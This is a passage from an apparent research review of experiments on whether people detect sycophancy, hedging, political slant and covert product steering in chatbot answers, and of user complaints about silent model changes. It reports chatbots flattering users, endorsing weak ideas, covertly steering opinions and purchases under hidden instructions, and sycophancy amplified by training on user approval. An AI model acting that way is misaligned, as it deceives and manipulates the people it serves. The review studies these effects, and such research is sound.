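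Distrusting the source doesn't seem to protect people much either. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower in quality, but the sycophantic reply influenced them just as much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise found that AI labels didn't make policy messages less persuasive. It also cites earlier evidence that people's ratings of political content don't necessarily match how much it persuades them.

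Manipulation can also influence people less without any sign that they notice it more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways of protecting people from manipulative tactics in AI conversations. One intervention, which appeared when it was needed, reduced how often people complied, but they didn't flag more manipulation during the conversation or report greater awareness of it afterwards. Similarly, heavy AI users in the debugging experiment suffered less from sycophancy but were no better at noticing it. People may develop protective habits, such as asking for alternatives, without recognizing the sycophancy or manipulation.

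Unnoticed sycophancy doesn't always push people further towards their initial view. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice made participants' choices less polarised, even though the chatbots favoured arguments for the side each user already leaned towards. Participants also didn't prefer more sycophantic advice. The advice may have reduced polarisation because even a biased discussion can raise arguments people hadn't considered. The replies in the conflict experiments were more one-sided, because they endorsed the user's behaviour outright.

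## Experiments that change hedging, values or recommendations

A chatbot can mislead people without flattering them, by sounding unsure of good advice, favoring one side of a public debate, or promoting the product its operator wants to sell. Most experiments measure whether these changes influence people, and only some also measure whether people notice them.

### How people read hedged answers

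Careful readers can tell weak wording from strong wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), annotators rated how certain a model's answers sounded on a seven-point scale, and the researchers grouped the ratings into weak, moderate and strong. Individual annotators matched human labels 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to a detection rate for hedging, but the annotators were selected for accuracy. The researchers tested 15 people in each of five languages and kept three of the six most accurate. They also dropped the roughly 5% of answers on which the annotators reached no consensus.

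Less carefully selected readers also notice hedges, at least blunt ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges in which one partner told another where to place a puzzle piece and the other replied. They rated the reply's apparent confidence at about 85 out of 100 when it had no hedges and between 56 and 59 when it was hedged.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether such wording also changes what people believe. They had three models explain their answers to exam or trivia questions at three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and at three lengths. Each of 179 participants saw 40 answers and estimated how likely each was to be correct. The estimates rose with each step up in confidence for all three models.

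However, the longer explanations differed in more than confidence. When told to sound unsure, the models also made up reasons for doubt. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5's unsure explanation suggested that the carts might not move in the same direction, which is impossible. Only the shortest versions, which gave the answer and a level of confidence without reasoning, kept the content the same.

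People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Hedging usually adds words, and the added length may restore some of the credibility that a hedged answer loses through its wording.

In a much larger experiment, the effect of expressed confidence was small. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Many of the screenshots expressed high or low confidence. Depending on the group, they did so with a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer, such as a suggestion to double-check because few sources gave the same instructions. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, the high-confidence versions averaged 3.77 and the low-confidence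 versions 3.62. The difference is a Cohen's *d* of about 0.16, so a high-confidence version would get a higher rating than a low-confidence one only about 55% of the time.

The results probably differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues mainly because each of Warren's participants saw only one answer. They had no other answers to compare it with, whereas someone who reads 40 soon learns that "I am not sure" is a change from the usual wording. Some participants may have overlooked the confidence cue and others may have seen it and ignored it, but Warren and colleagues didn't ask whether they had seen it.

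People also disagree about what an AI's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, who variously interpreted a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is accurate, or the share that comes from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

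### Noticing a hedge and knowing whether it is warranted

Readers can notice that an answer is hedged without knowing whether the hedge is warranted. In the puzzle experiment, one group read replies in which the researchers, who knew the correct placements, had hedged the mistakes. These readers became better at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones. Another group read replies hedged according to the model's own internal uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its mistakes. Both groups noticed the hedges, which were about equally frequent and lowered apparent confidence by about the same amount, but the second group showed no similar improvement. The comparison is exploratory, with 42 people in each group.

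The wording of ordinary answers may also be a poor guide to the model's certainty. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), survey respondents correctly perceived three levels of assertiveness that researchers had asked a model to use. But an automated measure of assertiveness correlated fairly well with people's impressions (0.55) and hardly at all with the model's internal certainty (0.064).

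Steyvers and colleagues compared how often people and models gave a correct answer a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, which is equivalent to the percentage correct in a two-option test. The result was 59% to 60% for people reading the models' default explanations and 75% to 78% for the models' own internal probabilities. Under the two-option formula, these percentages correspond to a d′ between 0.3 and 0.4 for people and between 0.9 and 1.1 for the models. The models' internal probabilities contained information about likely errors that their default explanations did not convey.

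Wording that matches the model's confidence would narrow this gap. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings where the expressed confidence happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, probably because they didn't know the subjects well enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

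Hedges can also change how much people rely on an answer even when the hedges are unrelated to whether the answer is correct. In one experiment, 290 people received answers to yes-or-no medical questions from an AI search tool that was right exactly half the time. One group saw no hedged answers. For the others, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or an impersonal equivalent, and the rest of the text stayed the same. Participants could look things up before giving their own answer.

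| Type of hedge | Wording | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Plain | 92% | 56% | 1.3 |
| First person | Hedged | 89% | 48% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal | Plain | 95% | 67% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal | Hedged | 83% | 52% | 0.9 |

In the d′ column, agreeing with a right answer counts as a hit and agreeing with a wrong one counts as a false alarm. Hedging shifted people's response bias, making them less willing to agree, but left their sensitivity (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) unchanged or slightly lower. People who saw first-person hedges still got more questions right overall than people who saw no hedges (73% against 64%), because agreeing less often helps when half the answers are wrong. With a more accurate AI, the same caution could lead to fewer correct answers.

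*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

Confident wording also distorts people's judgement of quality. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that varying the assertiveness of a model's outputs skewed how annotators judged the errors in them, and that annotators preferred the more assertive outputs. Someone trying to find an authentic answer might therefore reject a hedged one because it seems less accurate, and would look like a good detector of hedging without having thought about hedging. The same habit would lead them to the wrong choice if the authentic answer were the cautious one.

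### Writing assistants with an opinion

Answers with slanted values usually contain no error to find, and people often don't object to the slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third had no opinionated assistant. As the others typed, they received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad.

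Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. The share fell to 62% when the assistant completed a sentence the participant had already begun. In early trials, the model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

Afterwards, participants rated whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view disagreed. Among those with the opposite view, 30% disagreed, while more than half still found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Rathje and colleagues found the same asymmetry in political conversations with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots.

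The figures probably understate how many people noticed the slant, because the statement combines two questions. Someone who thinks social media does harm could notice that every suggestion was critical but still agree with the statement because they found the criticism reasonable. The split by opinion is also a little imprecise, because the researchers asked participants about their prior beliefs only at the end, after the assistant had slightly influenced how they remembered them.

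People's views shifted whether or not they noticed the assistant's slant. After using the assistant that favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). The effect on the posts was larger (*d* of about 0.5), partly because some people accepted suggestions to save time. But people who spent four to six minutes on the post were also affected, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help.

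Only a minority of participants thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Those who shared its view were more likely to think so (34%) than those who opposed it (about 20%). Participants who agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its suggestions, so they saw more evidence of its contribution.

Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people, had similar results (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing with suggestions that favoured it. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Even the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't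 explain the result.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance so they didn't have to rely on memory. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, but the control group's didn't. Most people who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

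Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Warnings about sycophancy also had little effect on people's judgements, but the reason may be different in the writing experiments. People who write with an assistant put the case in their own words, and may come to believe it because they have argued for it. The experiments weren't designed to test this.

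### Political slant in side-by-side answers

People see much more slant when researchers ask them to look for it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 contested political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers head to head, without knowing which model had written them, and judged their slant (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). They made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each.

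*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. One such answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence, so readers could have noticed the slant from the omissions as well as the conclusion.

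These are averages over many judgements, so they can reveal a slant that most individuals would miss in a single answer. They don't measure what share of people noticed it. They also can't be compared with a correct score, because the questions depend more on values than on facts.

The raters' own politics affected how much slant they saw. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant for all eight companies and Democrats for seven, but Republicans rated it as stronger. Hall reports a second round, with models available by late summer 2025, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats, who perceived a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models.

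This doesn't mean Republicans are better at detecting slant, because a Republican and a Democrat may perceive the same difference between two answers and disagree only about where the middle is. In signal detection terms, they would have the same sensitivity but different criteria. To compare their sensitivity, researchers would need to shift one answer in each pair by a known amount and ask each group which answer is further to the left.

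In one part of the study, the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, and people perceived the resulting answers as less slanted. Readers noticed the change without labels, which is probably the most direct evidence that people can perceive a shift in values. But the instruction also changed the wording. Harrison reports that the neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and that one from a Google model acknowledged uncertainty and set out the arguments on both sides. Readers may have been responding to the hedging as much as to the change in values.

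The neutral answer in this comparison is the altered one, so people who assume that chatbots are impartial by default would take it for the original. People who choose the answer they like better would often make the same mistake, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted.

Automated judges are a poor substitute for people here. Hall says that models' ratings of political bias frequently differ from those of ordinary Americans.

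### A chatbot that favours one book

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, asked people directly whether a chatbot had tried to influence them. They recruited 601 people in the UK and kept 528 after attention checks and other exclusions. Participants made a hypothetical purchase, choosing between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The books have similar prices and ratings, so few participants were likely to begin with a strong preference.

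Each participant spent ten minutes asking a shopping assistant about the books. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and had hidden instructions to subtly favour one book by stressing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, without lying. In one conversation, a participant said they liked fantasy and crime. The assistant, which was promoting the realistic novel *Norwegian Wood*, conceded that *Kafka on the Shore* might be the more natural choice, but then recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a chance to try something different.

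At the end, 61.2% of participants said they felt the bot had been trying to steer them. Of those, 96.3% correctly named the favoured book. If they had been suspicious of chatbots in general and guessed the book, only about half would have been right, so most must have noticed something about the conversation. One clue was repetition, as *Kafka on the Shore* came up an average of 14.5 times per conversation when the bot was promoting it and 8.7 times when it wasn't.

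Some participants may have inferred that the bot had pushed whichever book they came to prefer. Because the steering worked, this inference would often be correct.

Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of participants would have switched books if the bot had promoted the other one. People who noticed the steering were still significantly more likely to choose the book the bot favoured. The effect appeared stronger among those who didn't notice, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.09). Noticing may have had little effect because the bot's points were true. A reader who learns that a novel is moving and set in 1960s Tokyo can know why the bot mentioned those details and still find the book more appealing.

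The title says that chatbots can steer people without detection, which was true of a large minority of participants. But the conditions made detection easier than it would be in an ordinary shop. To avoid deceiving participants, the researchers told them beforehand that the bot acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They also offered a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering. The title's claim might therefore hold for more people outside the experiment, although a real shopper with money at stake could be more careful.

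### How far the rates can be compared

Across these experiments, people judged quite different things.

| Alteration | What people judged | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | How certain an answer sounds | 79–93% accuracy among selected annotators | Whether ordinary readers can tell that someone added the hedges |
| Slanted writing suggestions | Whether the suggestions were reasonable and balanced | 10% disagreed if they shared the slant, 30% if they opposed it | Ratings of an assistant without a slant |
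| Neutral instruction on political questions | Which way an answer leans | Neutral versions seemed less slanted on average | The share of individuals who saw the difference |
| Promotion of one book | Whether the bot was trying to influence their choice | 61.2% said yes | Ratings of a bot that favoured neither book |

The studies' conditions differed too much for the table to show that people notice a sales pitch at least twice as often as a political slant. Werner and colleagues told participants about the seller and paid them for correct answers, whereas the people with opinionated writing assistants had no such hint and were busy writing. A question about influence also invites more suspicion than one about balance.

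The bookshop experiment comes closest to a detection test, since participants had to say whether the bot was steering them and could be right or wrong about the direction. But every bot was steering, so there is no false-alarm rate, which was also true of the debugging experiment with sycophantic chatbots. With the hit rate of 61.2%, d′ would be about 1.6 if 10% of people using a neutral bot also said it was steering them, but only about 0.5 if 40% did.

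The experiments on hedging with ordinary readers measure how confident an answer seems, whether people believe it and whether they follow it. They don't test whether people can tell if a cautious answer is the model's usual one. A blunt "I am not sure" is easy to see, but many chatbots normally use hedges such as "perhaps" and "you may want to" when they give advice, so a reader could notice every one of them and still have no reason to think that anyone had changed the answer.

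## Blind votes, product tests and user complaints

AI companies collect far more data on which answers people like than on whether people notice altered ones. Users vote on pairs of answers, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and complain online when a chatbot seems different. People can react to an answer in these ways without realising that anyone has altered it.

### Why a vote can't show what people noticed

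Someone who compares an authentic answer with a sycophantic one can end up in any of four positions.

| | Prefers the sycophantic answer | Prefers the authentic answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Notices the sycophancy** | Sees the flattery and enjoys it | Sees the flattery and finds it off-putting |
| **Doesn't notice it** | Thinks the answer is simply more helpful | Finds the answer weaker, but not because of the flattery |

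A vote records the column but not the row. Suppose a share *n* of voters notice the sycophancy. If a share *a* of these people choose the sycophantic answer, and a share *b* of everyone else does, the sycophantic answer's total share of the vote is

*v* = *na* + (1 − *n*)*b*.

An even vote could mean that nobody noticed and everyone chose at random (*n* = 0, *b* = 0.5). It could also mean that everyone noticed and half preferred each answer (*n* = 1, *a* = 0.5). Or perhaps 60% noticed and mostly rejected the sycophantic answer (*a* = 0.3), while the other 40% mostly preferred it (*b* = 0.8).

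A lopsided vote is more informative than an even split. If two answers differ only in sycophancy and voters reliably prefer one, the sycophancy must have affected their choices, though they may not have recognised it.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared more and less sycophantic answers to 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy. A model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the more sycophantic version about half the time. LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

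The individual votes behind such a result can narrow down the explanation. If all three voters guess, they will all agree on 25% of pairs. If sycophancy suits some questions and not others, so that 80% of people favour the same version of any given pair, all three will agree on 52%. But if half the population always likes flattery and the other half never does, three randomly chosen voters will again agree on only 25%. To distinguish this from guessing, researchers need many votes from each person, because people with a firm taste will keep choosing the same kind of answer. They would still have to ask voters what difference they saw.

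### Choosing an answer without remembering it

People may not retain much of the answer they voted for. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers in a series of pairs and justify each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps.

In one case, a participant picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page replaced it with one claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

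The justification page showed only one answer, so the experiment tested people's memory of an unfamiliar text more than their ability to tell two texts apart. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the share of undetected swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, is probably too narrow because it treats every swap as independent, although the 18 detected swaps came from just 11 people.

Another nine participants detected no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, bringing the number who showed some awareness to 20 of the 50. Some of the nine may have suspected a swap without saying so, and others may have worked it out only when the questionnaire made them think back. Counting objections gives a lower figure than asking people directly.

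### What human votes rewarded in 2023

Votes matter because developers train models on them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then built a statistical model to predict people's choices from these comparisons. The statistical model correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing.

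Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a win, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user would raise a 50% chance to about 56% at most. An increase of that size could occur if 12% of voters always chose the agreeable answer and the rest guessed, or if nearly everyone noticed the agreement and slightly more people liked it than disliked it.

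Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from easy ones (sound can travel through a vacuum) to harder ones (the sun looks yellow from space). Crowdworkers saw a user state a misconception, then chose between a reply that agreed persuasively and one that explained the mistake. Five people judged each pair, making 1,330 choices in all. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

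The paper's most striking percentages describe a preference model, an automated scorer trained partly on human choices. The model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above a full correction 45% of the time.

The experiment made the falsehoods hard to spot. The researchers instructed a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 replies per misconception and used the one a preference model scored highest. The crowdworkers weren't allowed to look anything up. Those who chose the false reply most likely believed it, which puts them in the "unnoticed and liked" group. But they were judging replies to someone else, so their choices are weak evidence of how people vote when a chatbot agrees with them.

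### GPT-4o against GPT-5

The best-known public vote on a friendlier and a less friendly chatbot took place in August 2025. OpenAI had just replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold. VentureBeat describes a website where an anonymous developer let people compare the two. In each round, visitors saw two unlabelled answers to the same prompt and chose the one they preferred. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, the site showed them which model they had favoured.

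The developer, who knew both models well, instructed them to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it would be "too easy to see which one is which". This is informal evidence that length and layout gave the models away. Removing those clues kept people from voting for the model they recognised, but it also removed part of what users had been complaining about. One Reddit user, for example, was upset to get a single sentence where an older model would have written a short, cheerful paragraph.

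VentureBeat reports that a slight majority preferred GPT-5, judging by results that users posted on social media. People who post their results may differ from those who don't. If visitors were evenly split, but 10% of those who favoured GPT-5 posted their results and only 8% of those who favoured GPT-4o did, the posted results would favour GPT-5 by 56% to 44%.

Individual results can also be misleading. Someone who can't tell the models apart still has a 37.5% chance of favouring one of them by at least four to one over five rounds. Over 20 rounds, the chance of that falls to 1.2%. A user who had demanded GPT-4o's return but chose GPT-5 in 16 of 20 rounds would therefore have good reason to think they didn't prefer GPT-4o's wording in short, plain answers. They might still miss its longer answers, its formatting or its manner over a long conversation.

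In another comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, the data company Surge AI had evaluators rate which answer was better, label what was good or bad about each, and explain every label. Heiner's *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy* reports that the study covered 490 evaluators and 850 interactions. Surge AI summed up GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional", yet evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o. Some evaluators probably noticed the sycophancy and liked the answer anyway. The averages don't prove this, because the evaluators who objected to sycophancy may not be the ones who preferred GPT-4o. Surge AI's staff also read examples themselves, so "sycophantic" may partly reflect their own impression.

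In the voting system described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, users can also answer "both good" or "both bad", so people without a preference don't have to guess. However, two equally good answers can still be obviously different. The system reveals the models' names after each vote, so regular users can learn to recognise a model's style and the test may gradually stop being blind for them.

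Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* reports that its users ranked GPT-5 well below other models but GPT-5 Chat near the top. The August website used GPT-5 Chat, so its results may not apply to GPT-5 in general.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a rare case in which the public, a group of test users and a team of experts all used the same sycophantic model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes the tests before release.

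Automated evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version. It tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI called this version HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

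OpenAI's expert testers talked to the model at length, and some reported that it felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the results from users were positive.

The two sources differ on how precisely the experts identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem without raising a formal objection.

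The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

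| Observers | Exposure | What they could compare it with | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the A/B test | Everyday use before release | Side-by-side answers in some cases, otherwise memory | Liked it on average |
| Expert testers | Long sessions devoted to testing | Close knowledge of how the model should behave | Some felt it was off |
| The public | A few days of everyday use | Memory of the previous version | The most vocal users complained of flattery |

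The experts had clear advantages. They knew they were testing a new version, so their detection was prompted, and they had a detailed idea of what normal behaviour looked like. It is less obvious why the public complained so quickly when the test users hadn't.

The number of ChatGPT users alone could explain the public outcry, even if very few of them detected the flattery unprompted. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 noticed the flattery and complained, that would make 50,000 complaints. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would produce one. Users could also post examples, and anyone who had read one, such as the cereal café, would then be looking out for flattery.

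The A/B test's measures also couldn't distinguish whether users noticed the sycophancy from whether they liked it. Naveed and Fain's participants likewise gave the default and sycophantic chatbots similar ratings. A thumbs-up from someone who enjoys flattery looks the same as one from someone who believes it. OpenAI had also used these clicks as an additional reward in training. The company believes this, combined with other changes that had looked harmless individually, probably amplified the sycophancy.

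OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG, the version that OpenAI restored. Users who complained about HH had therefore noticed an increase over a level that was already high.

In March, before HH, Altman and other executives received many emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These users had noticed something unusual in its answers, but they thought it was insight.

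### How Reddit users spot sycophancy

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes how people came to recognise sycophancy in everyday use. The researchers searched the forum r/ChatGPT for 73 keywords and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, written by about 54,000 people between July and December 2025.

Many users recognised sycophancy by repetition. A single compliment on a good question is plausible, but some users noticed that nearly every answer opened with "Perfect" or "Excellent". Noticing such a pattern takes many conversations, which most experiments don't allow for.

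Others compared the answers with what they already knew. Someone building a start-up submitted deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT endorsed them all. This is a good test of whether a chatbot will criticise anything, but including some strong ideas would have shown whether it could tell good ideas from bad ones.

A third approach was to ask the same thing in different ways, sometimes while pretending to be someone else. If the answer changes to match the apparent wishes of the person asking, the chatbot is probably being sycophantic. But this test works only if the questions are equivalent. One user compared asking whether bananas might have caused a bad reaction with asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, two questions that an honest adviser would also answer differently. Because models vary their answers even to the same question, users need to repeat each version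 several times before treating a contradiction as strong evidence.

Finally, users compared ChatGPT with other chatbots, with books and search results, or with its own earlier versions. Of all these methods, only comparing versions is meant to detect a change. The others reveal sycophancy but can't show whether it is new.

Comparing versions from memory is also unreliable. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May were too agreeable. If the user meant 2025, this conflicts with OpenAI's account that the sycophantic update came out in April and was gone by May.

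Forum users also sometimes noticed sycophancy without disliking it. Some valued the validation, especially during a mental health crisis or after a trauma. One had learned to skip the compliments and look for the content. In a blind vote, those who valued validation might choose the sycophantic answer and the user who skipped compliments might have no preference, although all of them knew it was sycophantic.

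The study puts positive discussion of sycophancy at 9.96% and negative discussion at 9.46%. These figures come from automated counts of keywords and emotional words. The search terms included "letter", "press" and "upset", which appear in many posts on other subjects, so the near-equal percentages are weak evidence that opinion was evenly divided.

### When complaints about a silent change prove right

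Users often suspect that a company has secretly made its chatbot worse. Most well-documented cases involve competence, not sycophancy, but they show how hard it is to tell correct complaints from false alarms.

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirms the decline and attributes it to three bugs. One sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third interfered with how the model chose its next word. Some users had suspected a deliberate cut, but Anthropic denied ever reducing quality to cope with demand.

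The company was slow to find the bugs partly because the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. The routing bug initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After an unrelated change on August 29, the share grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour. To see why the share matters so much, suppose, as an invented example, that users complain about 5% of the replies affected by a bug and 0.1% of normal replies.

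| Replies affected | Complaints per 100,000 replies | Share of complaints about affected replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% |
| 0.8% | 139 | 29% |
| 16% | 884 | 90% |

Users are equally sensitive in every row (a d′ of about 1.45), but most complaints are false alarms in the second row and most are correct in the third. When a fault is rare, a company could reasonably doubt any one complaint even if its users were fairly good at detecting the problem.

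The bug also led users to give contradictory reports about whether Claude had become worse, though each could have been right about their own conversations. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

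Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three product changes that neither the company's evaluations nor its own staff's use of the tool had revealed at first:

- On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, which users experienced as reduced intelligence.
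- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- On April 16, it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

The second change is the clearest example of accurate unprompted detection. Users had complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools, as one would expect from a model that keeps losing its notes. Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product, so users may have been looking for a decline. The last was a change of style, but a broader evaluation later found a 3% drop in performance. Users who noticed it could have been responding to the shorter answers, the poorer code or both.

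In *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird*, Maio describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files to express the complaint that Claude felt "dumber" as measurable changes in behaviour. Programmers can check such complaints more easily than other users because they keep records and can see when code fails.

### Complaints that investigators couldn't confirm

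OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the team blamed a mix of smaller faults and changes in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features, and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

The complaints may still have had a real cause. In January 2026, an outside developer reported another bug in Codex. According to johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the bug had been present since a release on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. It might account for some of the October complaints, but not for earlier ones.

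Other cases end without a clear conclusion. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a 2026 discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user posted again to say that the model was catching errors but that they couldn't tell whether the problem had been fixed.

Researchers can't simply count confirmed complaints as hits and unconfirmed ones as false alarms. Anthropic's investigators initially failed to reproduce faults that turned out to be real. A company may also find some small fault whenever it looks hard enough, whether or not that fault caused the complaints.

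### Why complaints give no detection rate

Complaints give no hit rate, because they don't show how many people received altered answers or how many of them noticed. They come mainly from people who noticed something, disliked it and complained, so they miss people who noticed and approved, as well as those who switched to another chatbot without complaining. Complaints can also overcount detections, because some come from people whose chatbot hadn't changed, and one person may post many times.

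User complaints don't provide a false-alarm rate, because people who received normal answers and saw nothing wrong have no reason to post. Researchers therefore can't separate users' sensitivity from their response bias.

Complaints also influence one another, so they are not all independent observations. After someone claims in a popular post that a model has become worse, readers may pay closer attention to its mistakes. Some will notice a real change they had overlooked, while others will blame a change for mistakes the model has always made.

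A company could measure detection with the A/B tests it already runs. It would ask users of the new and old versions the same question, such as whether the chatbot's manner had changed in the past week. If 12% of users with the new version and 8% of users with the old one said yes, d′ would be about 0.23. Without the old-version group, the company might conclude that 12% of users had noticed the update, although about two-thirds of those who said yes would probably have said so anyway.

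## How test materials and raters affect the scores

Someone who picks out the sycophantic answer in a blind test may have noticed the flattery, or may have noticed only that the answer was shorter and had more exclamation marks. Detection scores can therefore change with the choice of texts and raters, even if people's ability to notice sycophancy stays the same.
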